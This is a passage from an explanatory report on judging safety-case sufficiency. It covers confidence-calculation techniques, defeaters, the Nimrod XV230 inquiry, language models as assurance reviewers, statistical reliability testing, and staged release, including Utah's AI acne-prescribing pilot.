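| Larger doubts about most hazards | 0.19 |

The method multiplies its inputs, so missing evidence visibly lowers the calculated confidence. Once the argument is damaged, counting the hazards differently changes belief only slightly, from 0.08 with two hazards to 0.057 with 20. The method also distinguishes ordinary doubts from a missing piece of evidence, which Cyra and Górski's method did not.

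The score of 0.60 for the argument with small doubts looks wrong, since it is higher than the score for the undamaged argument. In the stated inputs, confidence in four inferences rises from 0.99 to 1 and confidence in another falls from 0.99 to 0.9, which together should lower belief by about 5 per cent, to roughly 0.53. Correcting the score hardly changes the order of the results, but the example shows why it is worth recalculating a reply as well as the original criticism.

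Nešić and colleagues overstate their results when they take them as a strong indication that the calculation is sound. The tests check only whether belief moves in the right direction, and many formulas would pass. Squaring every result, for instance, would turn 0.56 into 0.31 and 0.057 into 0.003. Damaged arguments would still score far below undamaged ones, but a regulator with a threshold of 0.5 would reject the undamaged argument. Tests like these can rule out a technique, but a regulator can't use them to work out what its numbers mean.

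### Evidence from students and safety experts

Graydon and Holloway accept that a technique could fail on extreme cases and still be accurate on ordinary ones, but they point out that showing this would take studies of typical assessors working on typical arguments. They found only two attempts to collect evidence from people.

The 31 students in Cyra and Górski's experiment studied information technology and had attended a two-hour lecture on this kind of argument. The experimenters split them into three groups, one for each kind of reasoning step, and gave each student five simple arguments. When students judged the same conclusion twice, their two answers typically differed by 0.62 to 1.03 categories, about as much as their answers differed from the technique's results.

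That is encouraging, but Cyra and Górski had used the same answers to set the technique's conversion functions. A fair test would use some of the answers to set the functions and the rest to check them, and the published papers don't mention doing this. The experiment also measures agreement with students, who could all be wrong about the same argument. And it covers only single steps, while the problem with 20 hazards appears only when many judgements are combined.

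Nair and colleagues surveyed 21 safety experts, some picked personally and others recruited through LinkedIn. The experts watched a presentation and were then asked whether the approach would lead to more accurate assessments of evidence. Four strongly agreed, nine agreed and eight neither agreed nor disagreed. They may have wanted to please the presenters. Graydon and Holloway also doubt that the experts could know the answer, since accuracy depends on how well assessors choose weights and make judgements, and nobody had data on that.

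Several designers appeal to the mathematics instead. Nair and colleagues list reassuring properties of their theory. For example, a conclusion is fully "high" if all its premises are. Simple averaging also has this property, but it can give a different answer from their theory when the premises disagree. A sound theory of probability doesn't guarantee that a particular use of it is accurate.

### Studies that would settle more

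Of the studies Graydon and Holloway proposed, a test of repeatability would be the easiest, since it needs only several assessors and one safety case. A technique that fails the test isn't measuring confidence, but passing doesn't show that it is useful, because a technique that always gives a rating of "medium" would pass too.

To find out how much harmless differences between arguments affect the score, researchers could ask several teams to write a safety case for the same pump and score them all. If acceptable arguments from the same evidence score anywhere from 75 to 95 per cent, whether an argument passes a 90 per cent threshold would depend mostly on its writing style. The researchers could also plant known defects in some of the arguments to test whether defects affect the scores more than differences in style do.

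It is hardest to test whether calculated confidence predicts actual safety, especially at the high levels of confidence that matter for release. Suppose a technique gives 99 per cent confidence to each of 100 independent claims, but only 97 per cent of such claims are true, so it is wrong three times as often as it should be. There is still about a one in five chance that no more than one of the 100 claims turns out false, which would make the technique look well calibrated. Researchers could collect cases faster by checking subclaims, such as limits on component failure rates, which service records can confirm or refute long before enough accidents have happened to count.

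Later proposals have mostly offered more worked examples. Nešić and colleagues reran the counterexamples, Bloomfield and Rushby reasoned through them, and Herd and colleagues illustrated their 2026 technique with a simple new example. Diemert and Weber estimated how long several techniques would take, but did not assess whether the results would be right. Until a technique has passed tests with people and on real safety cases, a regulator has better grounds for investigating because of a low confidence figure than for approving a release because of a high one.

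## Judging sufficiency by challenge, review and residual doubt

Few safety case assessors calculate a confidence figure. They read the argument, look for reasons to doubt it, and decide whether the remaining doubts are serious enough to stop the release. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) turn this practice into a procedure that ends with a demanding standard.

### From the argument to a signed judgement

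The assessor starts with the logic. An argument is valid if all its parts connect to a single main claim and every branch ends in evidence or a stated assumption. Software can check this. A valid argument is sound if the evidence and each step of reasoning are also good, which takes human judgement.

Bloomfield and Rushby want every step to be deductive, so that if the subclaims and sideclaim are true, the claim above them must be true. If the subclaims only "strongly suggest" the claim, they argue, then either the reasoning is faulty or something is missing, and the missing part could hide a danger. Stating the missing part as a sideclaim, like the one about the infusion pump's hazard list, shows the assessor what to check, though it doesn't remove the doubt.

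The assessor then weighs the evidence by asking how much it should change someone's confidence in the claim. One measure, which Bloomfield and Rushby credit to Keynes, is the logarithm of P(C|E)/P(C), where P(C) is the probability of the claim before seeing the evidence and P(C|E) is the probability afterwards. Evidence that moves an expert from 50 to 90 per cent scores 0.26 in base 10, which Bloomfield and Rushby call "rather lukewarm". The score is zero if the expert was already at 90 per cent and stayed there. Assessors can also apply the idea without numbers.

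Good evidence can still support the wrong claim. During the Second World War, the US Army Air Force counted bullet holes in returning planes to decide where to add armour. It found 1.73 per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines, which seemed to favour armouring the fuselage, but the count left out the planes that had been shot down. The statistician Abraham Wald realised that planes hit in the engines were not coming back, and advised armouring the engines.

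Next comes the search for defeaters. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, distinguish three kinds, which for the pump might be:

- **Rebutting:** information that contradicts the claim, such as an overdose during a trial.
- **Undercutting:** a reason why the claim could be false even if everything offered in support is true, such as a hazard missing from the list.
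- **Undermining:** a reason to distrust the support itself, such as test results from an old version of the software.

The makers must refute each defeater, change the argument or the pump to overcome it, or justify accepting it as a residual doubt. The assessor then judges the residual doubts together.

A safety argument is finished when it is indefeasible, a standard Rushby took from epistemology, the study of justified belief. An argument is indefeasible if people have examined the credible objections so thoroughly that they are confident no remaining objection would change the decision. Some doubts can remain. The decision about the pump would probably stand if one of its thousand test runs had ended a minute early, but it might change if all the tests had used water and the real drug is much thicker.

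Finally, the assessor signs a statement of judgement. Bloomfield presented a template for one in May 2024, at a panel on go/no-go decisions held by Weinstock and colleagues. In it, the assessor judges the proposed system to be adequately safe or unsafe, or states that the safety case is insufficient to make a judgement. The third option lets an assessor refuse approval without claiming that the system is unsafe.

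The assessor must also explain why the judgement is sound. Under the template, this includes showing that they understand the system and how critical the decision is, have actively explored doubts, and have identified what evidence could disprove the claim. In the slides for Weinstock and colleagues' panel, Bloomfield also suggests asking "How wrong can I be?" and "How much does it matter?"

### Working through one defeater

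Suppose a reviewer notices that the pump's formal verification report is for software version 4.1, but the pump ships with version 4.2. The reviewer records a defeater: "The proof does not apply to the shipped software." The subclaim about hazard 1 and the main safety claim immediately become unsupported, but not false, because version 4.2 may be safe.

The makers reply that the update changed only the screen layout. In Bloomfield and Rushby's method, this reply can be a second defeater, aimed at the first, and it needs its own evidence. The makers supply a line-by-line comparison of the two versions. If the comparison showed that the changes could not affect the dose, it would refute the first defeater and the argument would hold as before. But the reply fails because the reviewer finds that the screen and the dose calculation share memory, so a mistake in the new layout could alter the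 dose.

The makers therefore run the proof again on version 4.2, and it succeeds. They keep the old defeater in the safety case, with a note on how they dealt with it, so that the next reviewer who wonders about versions can find the answer.

The reviewer also worries that the proof software could contain a bug. The makers can't rule this out, so they ask the assessor to accept it as a residual doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby require them to show that the chance of being wrong about the doubt, combined with its worst consequences, is below a "threshold for concern". Suppose the assessor puts the chance that a bug has hidden a real flaw at one in 10,000. A mechanical clamp would stop most of the resulting overdoses, leaving at worst one per 1,000 pumps each year. The added risk is then one in 10 million per pump per year. If the threshold is one in a million, the assessor can accept the doubt,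 and this defeater no longer blocks release.

### Gaining confidence by removing doubts

Goodenough and colleagues derive confidence from removing doubts. The idea goes back to Francis Bacon, who proposed in 1620 establishing a scientific theory by refuting the reasons why it might be false. When applied to safety cases, this approach is called eliminative argumentation.

Their example is a program with four blocks of code. The claim is that no block contains a glaring error, and a single test runs blocks 1, 2 and 4 successfully. They list eight defeaters. Four are that a particular block has never run successfully, and the test eliminates all of these except the one for block 3. The fifth is that the reasoning from successful runs to the claim is invalid, and a short proof eliminates it. The last three are that the testers' standard of correct behaviour is wrong, that the results come from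 another version, and that the record of which blocks ran is unreliable. These three and the doubt about block 3 remain, so confidence is 4/8. This means that four of the eight doubts have been removed, not that the claim has a 50 per cent probability of being true.

They prefer this count to a probability because it shows what the test achieved. If each of the four blocks has a one in 1,000 chance of a glaring error, the program is 99.6 per cent likely to be free of such errors before testing and 99.9 per cent likely afterwards, which looks like little progress, while the count rises from 0/4 to 3/4. But the two measures agree better than they seem to, because the remaining doubt also falls by three-quarters, from 0.4 to 0.1 per cent.

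A regulator can't set a release threshold on the count, because the count depends on how the author divides the argument. The test that gave 3/4 over blocks gives 1/2 over paths, because it covers one of the program's two possible paths. Goodenough and colleagues warn against comparing such figures. An author could also raise 4/8 to 12/16 by adding eight trivial defeaters and refuting them all. Bloomfield advised the 2024 panel to value the coverage, significance and diversity of defeaters more than their number.

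The four remaining defeaters are assurance deficits, meaning known gaps in the evidence or reasoning. Hawkins and colleagues proposed in 2011 that safety case authors discuss these in a separate confidence argument alongside the safety argument. For each step, the author shows that the support is credible, that the deficits have been identified, and that those still remaining are acceptable.

When a defeater turns out to be true, Goodenough and colleagues see only two choices. If a system sometimes fails in the cold, for example, its makers can fix it, or they can narrow the claim and tell users not to operate it below freezing. Narrowing the claim is cheaper, but it adds a sideclaim that users will read and obey the instruction.

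### When to stop, and how much doubt is too much

Bloomfield and Rushby describe indefeasibility as the "stopping condition" for assessment. It specifies what assessors should believe when they stop, but not how to check whether that belief is justified. A careless assessor will run out of objections sooner than a careful one. Goodenough and colleagues accept that nobody will ever find every defeater and recommend looking for as many as is "reasonable and practicable", but this doesn't tell assessors how to check whether they are justified in stopping either.

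An assessor can make the search for defeaters less arbitrary by looking for all three kinds at every step. Two teams could also search separately and compare lists to estimate how many defeaters both missed. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking and releasing one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. If one team finds 20 defeaters, the other finds 15, and ten are on both lists, there are probably about 30 (20 × 15 / 10). The teams have found 25 of them, so about five are still missing. This estimate will be too low if both teams tend to notice the same obvious problems.

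Adding up the doubts is no easier. Bloomfield and Rushby sort them into four levels. A significant doubt exceeds the threshold for concern by itself, so the makers must deal with it. A minor doubt doesn't, but many together might. For example, when a code-checking tool can't settle whether possible faults are real and a person has to review them, Bloomfield and Rushby write that "10 might be OK, but not 100". A group of minor doubts is manageable if its total stays below the threshold. Negligible doubts, such as warnings about programming style, stay below it even in large numbers.

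They don't specify where between 10 and 100 doubts the assessor should refuse, or how to set the threshold. With the invented figures for the pump, ten doubts like the one about the proof software add up to one in a million, which uses up the whole allowance. A hundred add up to one in 100,000, as much as the pump's release rule allows for all causes together. But this calculation needs the kind of numbers that a qualitative judgement was meant to avoid. Without them, two assessors can reach opposite verdicts on the same 40 minor doubts without either breaking a rule.

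### What practitioners do

For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people who had worked on real safety or security cases and had an average of 16 years' experience in assurance. All 19 relied on review by colleagues or independent reviewers, but only five described examining the argument step by step. Twelve had used defeaters and nine had used checklists.

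One participant's company had written a safety case for every release of its product before it first searched for doubts. The search found about 25 problems the earlier work had missed, and the company could not easily fix about 12 of them. This is a single anecdote, but it shows that a company can review a safety case repeatedly and still overlook many problems.

Only two participants had used a numerical method on a real system, and neither had a negative opinion of such methods. Thirteen others did. They doubted the results and worried that other people would trust them anyway. One imagined telling a regulator that the company was 86 per cent confident its system wouldn't hurt anyone, and then having to prove the figure.

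The most common barriers to assessing confidence, numerically or otherwise, were the extra work (13 participants) and poor guidance (12). Participants who used defeaters also complained that they had no stopping rule. They contrasted this with failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers go through the ways each component can fail and have criteria for when they are done. Some were unsure whether to leave resolved defeaters in the final document, where readers unfamiliar with the method might take them as admissions of fault.

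Fourteen participants used the results of these assessments to communicate with managers, customers and others, but only six used them to support a decision to deploy. Diemert and colleagues recruited people they knew, 13 of them in North America, so the proportions may differ elsewhere. Sixteen participants thought assessing confidence should be mandatory or at least recommended. Many who didn't say it should be mandatory held back because no method except review is widely accepted.

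### How review failed on the Nimrod

Review by several organisations can still fail badly. On 2 September 2006, the Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan and was lost, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official inquiry, attributed the fire to fuel that leaked onto an exposed hot pipe.

According to *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team drew up the Nimrod's safety case, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years, ended in March 2005 and cost more than £400,000.

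BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". Hazard H73, a catastrophic fire around the hot-air ducts, was both "Open" and "Unclassified". The danger that destroyed XV230 was on the list, but nobody had properly assessed it. Haddon-Cave found that at handover meetings in 2004 BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the job, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open. The ministry's project team signed off the work without checking it carefully.

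Under Bloomfield and Rushby's rules, an open hazard would have counted as an unanswered defeater, leaving the claim that the aircraft was safe unsupported. A reviewer could have applied the rule without any special method, by reading the hazard list and asking about the unfinished entries. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* quotes the inquiry's remark that the ministry and QinetiQ "did not ask some intelligent questions".

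In November 2004, four months before the safety case was complete, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. According to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the inquiry concluded that this should have been a "wake up call". Nobody was monitoring trends in fuel leaks or had analysed the history of duct failures. The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Britain's nuclear regulator now includes an appendix on the Nimrod's safety case in its guide for inspectors.

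A signed statement like Bloomfield's might have made the reviewers hesitate, because they would have had to write that they had actively explored doubts. It would not have stopped a reviewer who believed that a glance at the summary was enough.

### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks part of the problem is that people whose job is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and a regulator who reads their argument may start to think the same way. She wants certification to concentrate on trying to show that the system is unsafe. Haddon-Cave similarly complained that the conclusions of safety cases tend to be the ones the customer or designer wants.

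The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) accepts that bias is a problem but warns that looking only for danger could create the opposite bias. It proposes that a safety case argue both that the system is safe and that it is unsafe, much as a court hears two sides. It adds that a well-made safety case can be successful even if it shows that the system does not yet meet its main claim, because people need to know that. It also suggests that engineers ask colleagues "Why am I wrong?", because "Am I right?" tends to attract answers only from people who agree.

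Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some criticisms of safety cases as false, such as the idea that developers produce them only at the end of a project. But they consider confirmation bias a credible risk.

Others doubt that safety cases are especially prone to confirmation bias. In a mailing-list thread titled *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Peter Ladkin (2014) asked why the engineers who certify civil aircraft without safety cases don't suffer from the same bias "in spades". Another message from that debate, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, describes companies that submit the same material for the same equipment under both systems, and reports seeing no systematic bias in how assessors treat it.

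These replies draw on personal experience, and bias is hard to notice in oneself. Even if they are right, they show only that safety cases are no worse than the alternative. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research suggesting that producing a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible. If so, asking authors to be more objective won't be enough, and somebody with no stake in the release should look for the defeaters.

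### Language models as reviewers

A language model can't lose a contract by criticising a safety case, and it can review every draft cheaply. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) tested four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) on four published assurance cases, including one for an infusion pump. Each model reviewed the cases for clarity, correct notation, sufficient detail and weaknesses in the argument, with three styles of instruction and five runs of each, for a total of 960 reviews.

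The models' reviews were much more informative when the prompt gave step-by-step guidance than when it was a bare request. One of the researchers rated how informative the reviews were, from 1 (best) to 5, and the models' average scores ranged from 1.1 to 2.05 with guidance and from 2.65 to 3.65 without it. In the infusion pump's safety case, DeepSeek-R1 flagged a gap that a human reviewer would want to know about: the claim "Overinfusion is mitigated" had nothing supporting it. It suggested adding test results, a hazard analysis or clinical data.

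All four models also made things up. Some reviews referred to parts of the argument that didn't exist, and others failed to list all the duplicated items when told to. The models' average grades for the safety cases were similar, but they rarely agreed on individual grades. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance), was between −0.16 and 0.15. This measure understates how close some grades were, because it treats grades of 2 and 3 as no closer than grades of 1 and 5. Still, a regulator couldn't base a verdict on grades like these, and Yu and colleagues conclude that human reviewers are still needed.

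The experiment can't show how many defects the models missed, because nobody had a full list of the defects. The error rates probably no longer apply, because the models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025 and today's are much stronger.

Researchers also use language models to write defeaters, and *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) deals with how to judge them automatically. A model can produce hundreds of objections to a safety case in minutes. If each one blocks the main safety claim until somebody answers it, the assessor will need a quick way to dismiss those that aren't credible, and could dismiss an important one by mistake.

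## How much testing and operating experience a claim needs, before and after release

Reviewers who search for doubts seldom put a number on the doubt that remains, but engineers routinely do so when they test a system statistically. They give a limit and a confidence level together, as in "95 per cent confidence that the probability of failure on demand is below one in 1,000".

### How many tests without a failure

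Take the alarm that cuts off a malfunctioning infusion pump. The engineers create a fault, check that the alarm stops the flow, and repeat. If the alarm fails with probability p each time, the chance that it gets through n demands without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. For confidence C that the true probability is below p, the engineers need enough tests that an alarm as bad as p would have only a 1 − C chance of passing them all:

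(1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − C, so n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

| Limit on the probability of failure | Tests for 95% confidence | Tests for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Raising confidence from 95 to 99 per cent takes only about 50 per cent more tests, but making the limit ten times as strict takes ten times as many.

These numbers are achievable for many protective systems. Bishop and colleagues report that after Britain licensed the Sizewell B reactor, extensive testing of its shutdown software under realistic conditions supported the accepted figure of 10⁻³ with high confidence.

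*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that "95 per cent confidence" in this calculation means that a system worse than the limit would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of passing. It does not mean that an assessor should be 95 per cent sure that the system meets the limit, because how sure they should be also depends on what they knew before the tests.

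### Why testing can't show one failure in a billion hours

Some requirements are much stricter. In civil aviation, the usual limit for catastrophic failures is one per billion flight hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this limit is not unreasonable, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

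To claim with confidence C that the failure rate is no higher than λ per hour, a system must run for −ln(1 − C) / λ hours without a failure. For a rate of 10⁻⁹ at 95 per cent confidence, that is about three billion hours, or roughly 340,000 years. A thousand copies running day and night would need about 340 years.

Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, examined the obvious ways around this in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. One is to record how the failure rate falls as programmers fix bugs, then extrapolate. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six fixes. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required level after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years because it would appear so rarely.

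Engineers can also have three teams write the program separately and let the system take a majority vote. If each version fails once in 10,000 hours and the failures are independent, two of the three will fail together about three times in 100 million hours. But suppose the teams made similar mistakes, and two versions fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and engineers who then assumed independence would think the system over 300 times as safe as it is. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, joint failures were much more common than they would be if the versions failed independently.

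Butler and Finelli find one exception. If a system rarely receives inputs and engineers can test each one quickly, they can cover years of service in a short test. A system that receives one input a month and takes a tenth of a second per test would need only about 16 days of testing. This helps to some extent with the pump's alarm, but not with flight controls, which take ten or more inputs a second.

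Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion by asking what an observer should believe. Somebody who starts with no opinion and watches a system run for t hours without failing should give it a 50:50 chance of running for another t hours. To give it the same chance of running for a billion hours, that person would first have to watch it for a billion hours. A good record with earlier products doesn't make up for too little observation. If a development method has succeeded in all n of its past uses, their formula gives it a chance of (n + 1) / (n + 2) of succeeding next time, which is only 92 per cent after ten successes.

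They were also sceptical of mathematical proof, partly because proofs can contain mistakes. Improvements in computer-checked proof since 1993 have weakened this worry, but a proof still can't show that the specification is right.

### What the tests take for granted

The formula assumes that the tests resemble real use, that the system stays the same, and that the testers notice every failure.

Suppose the engineers run 2,995 tests on the alarm, but the tests cover only 300 situations, each repeated about ten times. If the software always responds to the same situation in the same way, the repeats add nothing, and the tests support a limit of about one in 100 instead of one in 1,000. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes a way to account for tests that may be related, but somebody still has to judge how closely they are related.

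A bug fix breaks the second assumption. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad fix can do any amount of harm, so strictly the engineers should restart the count from zero. If they had planned to allow one failure and left the alarm unchanged, they would need about 4,740 tests in total, counting both passes and failures, to support the same limit at 95 per cent confidence.

Missed failures weaken the result in proportion. If the testers notice only half of the alarm's failures, 2,995 tests with no observed failures support a limit of one failure in 500.

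Even when testers notice every failure, they may not record enough about it. The alarm can fail by missing an overdose or by stopping a pump that was working properly, and if testers log both as "failure", assessors can't tell them apart. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions from such coarse records even when they try to be cautious. They also note that when a safety monitor steps in, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. If a patient is fine after the alarm stops the pump, testers can't tell whether the alarm prevented any harm.

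Doubt about these assumptions limits how much confidence testing can provide. If the assessor is 95 per cent sure that the assumptions hold, and would disregard the tests if they didn't, no number of tests can raise confidence above 95 per cent. The release rule requires 99.1 per cent, so the pump's makers would do better to check how realistic the tests are than to run more of them.

### Starting from the confidence in the safety case

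When the engineers test the alarm, they already have evidence from design reviews, proofs and experience with similar products. Bayes' theorem can combine this evidence with the test results, but it requires an initial probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody can honestly supply those probabilities. If the tests produce few or no failures, the probabilities the assessor made up would strongly affect the answer.

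Conservative Bayesian inference, the worst-case method mentioned earlier, leaves the assessor little to invent, because it requires stating only one or two beliefs that the safety case can justify.

In 2011, Bishop and colleagues considered an expert who is 99 per cent confident that a system's probability of failure on demand is below 0.0005. Before any tests, the worst case is again a 1 per cent chance that the system always fails, so the probability of failure on the next demand could be as high as 0.0105, or one in 95.

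Then the system handles 50 demands without failing, which a system that always fails could not have done. The worst case is now a system that fails about once in 50 demands, because a much worse one would probably have failed already and a better one would be less likely to fail on the next demand. By Bayes' theorem, the expert's doubt also falls from 1 per cent to about 0.4 per cent. The probability of failure on the next demand is therefore at most about 0.996 × 0.0005 + 0.004 × 0.02, or 0.00057. That is about one in 1,750, compared with one in 95 before the 50 demands.

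Further tests add little, because the worst case cannot fall below 0.0005 when the expert has stated no belief about lower values. To get a lower figure, the expert would have to justify another statement, such as a 10 per cent chance that the system has no faults.

Zhao and colleagues give a formula for confidence in a limit. Suppose the assessor starts with confidence θ that the system meets a strict design target, ε, and wants to know whether it meets a looser limit, p. After n tests without a failure, the confidence is at least:

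θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

If the alarm's design target is one failure in 10,000 demands and the limit is one in 1,000, the number of tests for 95 per cent confidence depends heavily on θ:

| Initial confidence in the design target | Tests without a failure |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5,710 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 90% | 830 |

The simple formula gives 2,995 tests whatever the assessor believed beforehand. A strong safety case can therefore replace over 2,000 tests, while a sceptic needs almost twice as many as the formula gives. An assessor who started out 10 per cent confident would be only 62 per cent confident after 2,995 tests without a failure.

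It therefore matters where the 90 per cent came from. Nobody has shown that the techniques for calculating confidence from an argument produce figures that could go into this formula. Zhao and colleagues suggest starting from the fraction of similar systems, put through the same checks, that turned out to be free of dangerous faults. That is a better basis than a score calculated from the argument, but few companies have records of enough similar systems.

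Updates also require more testing. Suppose the alarm passes its 830 tests and the makers then change the software. If the assessor is 99 per cent sure that the new version is no worse, Zhao and colleagues' method for changed systems requires about 240 more tests. If the assessor is only 80 per cent sure, it requires about 2,190, far more than the original needed. In the worst case, the old version passed because it was excellent and the update ruined it, which the old version's good results can't rule out.

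A calculation that is cautious for one claim may not be cautious for another. Zhao and colleagues show that the worst-case beliefs for the average probability of failure are not the worst case for confidence that the probability of failure is below a limit. Using them to calculate that confidence gives too favourable an answer, so the assessor has to repeat the search for the worst case whenever the claim changes.

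### Releasing a system in stages

When no practical test can show whether a system is safe enough, a regulator can release a few units, watch them closely, and expand only if they do well. For this to work as a decision method, the limit on exposure at each stage and the criteria for moving to the next stage or withdrawing the system must be set before the first unit is released.

In the earlier example, for an assessor with 80 per cent confidence in the pump's safety argument, the overall risk was about one serious overdose per 500 pumps per year, mostly because the argument might be wrong. At that rate, the regulator should expect about 20 serious overdoses in the first year if it releases all 10,000 pumps at once, but only 0.05 if it releases 50 pumps for six months.

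That greatly reduces total harm, but it doesn't reduce the risk to the patients on those 50 pumps, and each pump is still far riskier than the regulator tolerates. The first stage therefore needs extra protection that later stages may not need, such as a nurse who checks the dose every hour.

A second argument can also reduce the risk. In an example from Strigini (2025), an assessor is 90 per cent confident that the failure probability is 10⁻⁷, but can claim nothing better than 10⁻² if that is wrong. The overall probability of failure is then about 10⁻³. Strigini suggests adding a "backup claim", such as 10⁻⁴, based on facts that don't depend on the main argument. If the assessor were 99 per cent sure of the backup claim even when the main claim was wrong, the overall probability would fall to about 2 × 10⁻⁵.

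A small first stage also gives the regulator little evidence. Fifty pumps used for six months provide 25 pump-years of experience. If the safety argument is wrong and each pump has a one in 100 chance per year of giving an overdose, there would still be a 78 per cent chance of seeing no overdoses in that time. A first stage without an overdose would therefore raise confidence in the argument only from 80 to 84 per cent.

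*How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) considers a case with the same figures, measured per demand. With 80 per cent initial confidence in a limit of 10⁻⁵, about 1,000 demands without an accident would bring the worst-case risk down to 10⁻⁴. For the pump, that means about 1,000 pump-years, or 50 pumps running for 20 years. The regulator has to expand the pump's use before it has all the evidence it would like, so it needs a rule for how fast to expand.

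The same three researchers had proposed one two years earlier. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculate how much further a system can run before the chance of an accident exceeds a chosen level. They call this the "confidence horizon". It depends on the initial probability that the system has no dangerous design fault and on how long it has already run without an accident. For 95 per cent confidence that there will be no accident:

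| Initial probability of no dangerous fault | Further operation supported |
|---|---|
| 50% | One-fifth of the experience so far |
| 82% | As much again |
| 90% | Three times as much |
| 92% | Five times as much |

The horizon is shorter when a fleet is growing. At a constant size, one good year at the 92 per cent level supports five more years. If the makers add units at a steady rate from the start, one good year supports only about 17 months. In another example, five vehicles run on a closed site for two years, then the operator adds ten a month, and the horizon drops to about ten months. If the operator instead adds three a month for the first year and ten a month after that, the horizon never drops below about 15 months.

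A single serious event may be enough to justify withdrawal. Suppose confidence in the pump's argument has reached 99.1 per cent when a patient receives a serious overdose. That event is 1,000 times as likely if the argument is wrong (one in 100 a year) as if it is right (one in 100,000), so confidence falls to about 10 per cent. A rule that suspends use after one overdose would cause few false alarms. Over 1,000 pump-years, it would suspend use about 1 per cent of the time if the argument is right and almost always if it is wrong.

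The makers should agree to this rule before release because after an accident they will find it easy to explain it away. Zhao and colleagues consider a company that puts its first fatal accident down to bad luck and asks to continue testing. Sometimes the company will be right, but the regulator can't tell whether it is from how confident it sounds. Near misses need a criterion too, since they are more common than accidents and give an earlier warning.

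### An AI that prescribes acne treatments

Utah began a staged release of this kind in October 2026. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes an AI from Nolla Health that can prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. The pilot lasts a year and covers only treatments applied to the skin, according to Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*.

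Suppose the physicians find no harmful mistake in the first 100 patients. By the simple formula, this gives 95 per cent confidence that the AI makes such a mistake for fewer than 3 per cent of patients. If the true rate were 1 per cent, the physicians would still have a 37 per cent chance of finding none. After 500 patients without a mistake, the limit falls to 0.6 per cent, or one in 167. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take 2,995 patients without a mistake, and below one in 10,000 almost 30,000.

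These figures assume that the physicians catch every harmful mistake. If they catch only half, the limits double. The first 500 patients may also include very few of the people for whom mistakes matter most. If one patient in 200 has a condition that makes a particular cream unsuitable, the first 100 will probably include nobody with that condition, and the first 500 only two or three.

The first stage exposes patients to little extra risk, because a patient gets a harmful prescription only if both the AI and the physician are wrong. The risk rises in the second stage, when the physician sees the decision only after the AI has made it. At the 3 per cent limit, about 12 of the next 400 patients could receive a harmful prescription before anyone noticed.

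For somebody with no prior opinion of the AI, Littlewood and Strigini's reasoning gives only about a one in five chance that the AI will make no harmful mistakes on those 400 patients, even after a perfect first 100. To be 95 per cent confident that it will make none, an assessor using the confidence horizon would have to start out about 91 per cent sure that the AI had no fault that could cause a harmful mistake. Most of the confidence in the second stage must therefore come from earlier evidence, such as tests on past cases, rather than from the first 100 patients.

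In the third stage, the size of the sample strongly affects how soon harm is found. Suppose the AI treats 1,000 patients a week, a physician checks 50 of them, and 1 per cent of the prescriptions are harmful. The physician has about a 40 per cent chance of finding a harmful one in a given week. On average, the physician would take two weeks to find the first one, and by then about 20 patients would have received a harmful prescription.

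This may be acceptable for acne creams. A bad choice of cream will usually cause much less harm than a wrong dose of a heart drug, and restricting the AI to skin treatments limits the harm even if it performs much worse than expected. But 500 good acne prescriptions would be very little evidence that the AI could safely prescribe anything else.

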